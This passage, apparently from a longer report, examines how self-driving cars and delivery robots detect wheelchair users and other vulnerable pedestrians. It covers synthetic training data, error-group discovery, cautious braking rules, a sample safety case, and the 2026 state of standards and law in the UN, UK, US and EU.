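A team can simulate as many wheelchair users as it wants, but *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that models trained only on artificial images do much worse on real ones. To address this, the paper inserts virtual pedestrians into real street photographs and trains a network to match the lighting.

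Realistic surfaces help some sensors more than others. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) used generated faces to vary a set of virtual pedestrians. Mixing these pedestrians with real data made camera detectors more robust, but three-dimensional detectors were sensitive to differences in shape between virtual and real people. Changing the face while keeping the same body adds nothing to what lidar measures. For wheelchair users, a team would have to model new chairs and postures, which takes more work.

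Adding synthetic data can also make a model worse. *NavAble* (2026) tested this on images meant to help blind people find things like handrails, lifts and door buttons, so its results concern rare objects rather than rare people. It scored models from 0 to 100 on how well the area they marked matched the true area. Adding synthetic images raised the scores of five models by 2.3 to 7.2 points and lowered those of two others by 7.1 and 3.0 points. One of those two fell from 40 to 19 on handrails but rose from 73 to 82 on lifts. Developers therefore can't assume that a gain for one class will extend to other classes, or that a gain in someone else's model will extend to theirs.

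*A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) had similarly mixed results with a model that describes pedestrians already detected. It generated extra images for only two or three rare attributes out of 52, including being under 16, yet overall accuracy improved. But for some attributes, adding more images did not keep helping, perhaps because the model was learning quirks of the generated images.

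Simulation may be more useful for teaching a robot how to respond to people. *SidewalkBench* (2026) retrained a navigation model for pavement robots on scenes of people crossing in front of the robot or gesturing to it, the two pedestrian situations in which models had done worst. Planning software supplied the correct action in each simulated scene. The model then did better in simulation and in the real world, though the experiment was preliminary.

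Moura argues that developers should not use synthetic data as a substitute for better data on disabled people. The argument is strong for testing, because a simulated test can't reveal how real people differ from the simulation. It is weaker for training, where it doesn't matter much that the data is synthetic if it helps a detector find more real wheelchair users in a separate test.

### Finding groups with high error rates

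Automatic error discovery looks for groups that nobody thought to list. A typical method has five steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled people who were not in its training data, and record whom it misses.
2. Use an image model to turn each person's picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers.
3. Group similar pictures together and calculate the miss rate in each group.
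4. Have reviewers look at the worst groups and work out what the people in them have in common.
5. Collect new examples of those people and test again.

The last step guards against chance findings. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people regardless of who they are, and the software makes 1,000 groups of 50. About 25 of those groups will have a miss rate of 20% or more by luck. A reviewer who looks hard enough will find something that the people in each of these groups have in common.

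Khoshkdahan and colleagues' posture study found that leg position affected miss rates, although nobody had labelled it. A fully automatic search might uncover effects like this, but the researchers had decided in advance which postures to compare. No study described here has used such a search to find a mobility-aid group that a driving detector was missing.

The method also depends on the labels. If annotators overlooked a person, the software can't count that person as a miss. The method also can't find a group if only one person in the data moves like Adam.

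### Braking without recognising anyone

A vehicle can protect people it fails to recognise if it brakes for any solid obstacle on the occupancy grid described earlier. But if the software ignores everything less than 30 centimetres high as kerb or road surface, it may miss a person lying down. The planner also treats a solid object with no label as stationary until the tracker has established its speed, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe.

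A more cautious rule is to treat any unidentified object that could be a person as a vulnerable person, who might move at a child's running speed. How sure should the vehicle be before it brakes? If *p* is the probability that the object is a person in danger, braking is worthwhile when

p × harm of a collision > (1 − p) × harm of a needless stop

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake whenever *p* is above about 0.01%. Slowing slightly does less harm than stopping, so it is worthwhile at even lower probabilities.

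At Waymo's recent mileage, one needless stop every 50 miles would mean about 11,200 a day across the fleet. If one in 100,000 led to an injury, for example when a following car failed to stop, the rule would cause an injury about every nine days. Uber tried to avoid this kind of harm by delaying braking for one second, but the delay made the car far more dangerous. Better sensors are a safer way to reduce false alarms, because an object that camera, lidar and radar all detect is less likely to be steam or a plastic bag.

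Some labelling errors are harmless under such a rule. For example, labelling another kind of pedestrian as a child would make a car more careful than it needed to be. When Ma and colleagues stopped penalising these errors, their score for children with camera and lidar combined rose from 32.1 to 44.7.

A car doesn't need to recognise children to slow down in places where they are likely to appear. Driving 200 metres past a school at 13 mph instead of 25 adds about 16 seconds. Rows of parked cars are harder. If a running child could come into view 2 metres from the car's path, the car can go no faster than 7 km/h by the earlier calculation, and a 500-metre street takes more than four minutes instead of one minute at 30 km/h. Moving over by a metre raises the limit to 22 km/h and cuts the extra time to about 22 seconds. Where there is room to move over, a company can remove much of the risk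 with little delay, but removing it on every street would make its cars too slow to be useful.

### What the safety standards require

Three industry standards set out how developers can argue that a vehicle is safe. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a wheelchair. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer can test a known scenario, such as a wheelchair user crossing at night, but one travelling backwards is an unknown scenario until somebody thinks of it. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search widely enough for unknown ones to argue that few remain.

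ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends safety engineering to the data. Developers specify what a dataset must contain, analyse how gaps in it could cause harm, check it against the specification, and maintain it after release. A developer who specified only "pedestrians" could meet that specification with no wheelchair users in the dataset, whereas one who specified "wheelchair users, manual and powered, day and night" would have to show that the dataset included them.

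UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. Koopman led its development. Its long lists of things developers should consider make it harder to forget a hazard, and it requires an independent assessment. It also goes furthest in naming vulnerable groups, since the lists include children and people with disabilities.

None of the three sets a maximum miss rate, a minimum number of encounters, or a share of the dataset for any group. This is reasonable because the right number depends on the vehicle's speed and where it operates. But two companies could follow the same standard and require very different evidence of themselves.

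### A short safety case for wheelchair users

A hypothetical company wants to run driverless taxis in one city at up to 50 km/h. Its main claim is that the cars are at least as safe around wheelchair users as a careful and competent human driver would be. It has staged 300 encounters with 60 people who regularly use wheelchairs.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects wheelchair users in time to stop. | It did so in all 300 staged encounters. | Only 60 people took part, and none of them travels backwards. |
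| It predicts their movement well enough. | The company reports large prediction errors separately for wheelchair users. | Few recordings show someone joining the road because a dropped kerb is missing. |
| It brakes even if it doesn't recognise them. | It stopped on a track with its pedestrian detector switched off. | The obstacle was stationary and in plain view. |
| It leaves them enough room. | It kept 1.5 metres away in simulation. | Engineers chose the distance without asking wheelchair users. |
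| The evidence still holds after an update. | The company replays old recordings through each new version. | People in a recording can't react to what the new version does. |

The case is useful because it shows how far the evidence falls short of the claim. If each person's five encounters succeed or fail together, a perfect record with 60 people shows only that the car probably fails with fewer than about 5% of wheelchair users like them. Nobody measured how a careful human driver would have done, either. An assessor should not accept the main claim as it stands. The company could recruit more people, lower the car's speed limit, or make a narrower claim.

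### The law in late 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a "global technical regulation" for a partly overlapping set of countries that includes the United States. Both cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road and systems with no driver, and both require a safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

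UN Regulation 185, the version for vehicle approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

These rules contain duties but few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global version, quotes a requirement that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance", but adds that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Much therefore depends on the judgment of the official who reviews the safety case. China plans a national version with more detailed provisions, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

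The drafters have also debated whom the rules cover. An annex to the regulation lists pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). One proposal would interpret "other road user" to include those who can't be expected to follow traffic rules, "such as children and animals" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Safety cases would then have to allow for their unpredictable behaviour. If adopted into the guidance, this interpretation would give an assessor a clear reason to ask for evidence about children. It would help wheelchair users less, because they know the rules but may be unable to get out of the way.

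In October the Netherlands proposed regulating the AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's internal processes, including how it manages data. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, one advantage is that this would avoid AI test procedures for each product and new approvals for updated models. But unless the process required an outside check, nobody outside the company would check whether an update had made the vehicle worse at detecting wheelchair users.

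Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which it will use to decide which vehicles to authorise. The draft has ten principles and aims for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft and lists protecting vulnerable road users among the draft's aims in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In a statement to the UK Parliament (2025), the government named disabled people among those the Act's measures should protect. An assessor could cite these aims to demand separate results for wheelchair users, but a company could also try to satisfy them with an average result for all pedestrians.

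American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the global rules, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy them into its own law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

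California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles. A company that applies to deploy has to describe its testing and certify that its vehicles are safe. A revision of these rules that the DMV first proposed in April 2025 adds a safety case. The Public Utilities Commission separately licenses paid rides and collects figures on trips in wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The state therefore tracks service to wheelchair users as passengers, but it doesn't require a miss rate for wheelchair users crossing the road.

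The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring coverage. It requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the groups of people the systems will be used on. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety. But the Act leaves road vehicles to vehicle approval law, including the European Commission's (2022) rules for fully automated vehicles. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it only has to take the Act's data requirements into account.

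Robots are more likely to fall directly under the Act as adopted in 2024. A robot counts as high-risk if its AI performs a safety function, such as stopping before it hits someone, and if machinery law requires an outside body to assess the robot. A robot whose AI only decides which room to clean would not qualify. The duties for products don't yet bind anyone. They were due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to August 2028.

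### Whether to require results by group

Disability advocates want companies to find these failures before deployment. Moura calls for outside audits that involve disabled people as well as technical experts, and says the burden of proof should not fall on the people a failure would hurt. Fairness researchers argue for the same policy on statistical grounds, because a system's average performance can look excellent even when it performs badly for a small group. Ma and colleagues, for example, call for rigorous bias checks before developers use large pre-trained models in driving.

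Consumer Reports warns that without independent review safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", though it doesn't ask specifically for results by group. In its December 2024 survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Checking how vehicles detect and respond to children and wheelchair users would be a natural part of that test.

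Developers reasonably worry about privacy. To report how its cars treat disabled pedestrians, a company would have to search its recordings for strangers who look disabled and label them. Some of these people would object to being labeled, and some would be labeled incorrectly. European law specially protects health information, although the AI Act allows limited use of such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Moura shares the concern about privacy and wants protection for people who choose to disclose less.

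Testing with paid volunteers avoids most of this problem. They can describe their own disability, agree to how the company uses the recordings, and withdraw. Road data would still be valuable for children, whose ages police usually record after a crash, but testers can find out whether a car detects wheelchair users without labelling every passer-by.

Another objection is that companies will design for the test. If the law required a miss rate of at most 1% with one standard wheelchair, engineers could train their detector on that wheelchair and neglect others. A public table of results could also mislead buyers and regulators, because two equally safe cars could easily record one failure and five failures in 300 encounters each by chance. An independent laboratory can reduce both problems by changing the chairs, people and routes without notice, and by publishing the number of participants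 and the margin of error next to each result.

These objections are good reasons to design the tests carefully, but they don't justify having no tests. Requiring published results from staged tests for children and wheelchair users would be practical now, even if regulators disagreed about the pass mark. Extending the requirement to deaf people or people with dementia would be harder, because a vehicle usually can't detect their disability. For them, a regulator would do better to test whether the vehicle stays safe when a pedestrian doesn't hear it or stops halfway across the road.
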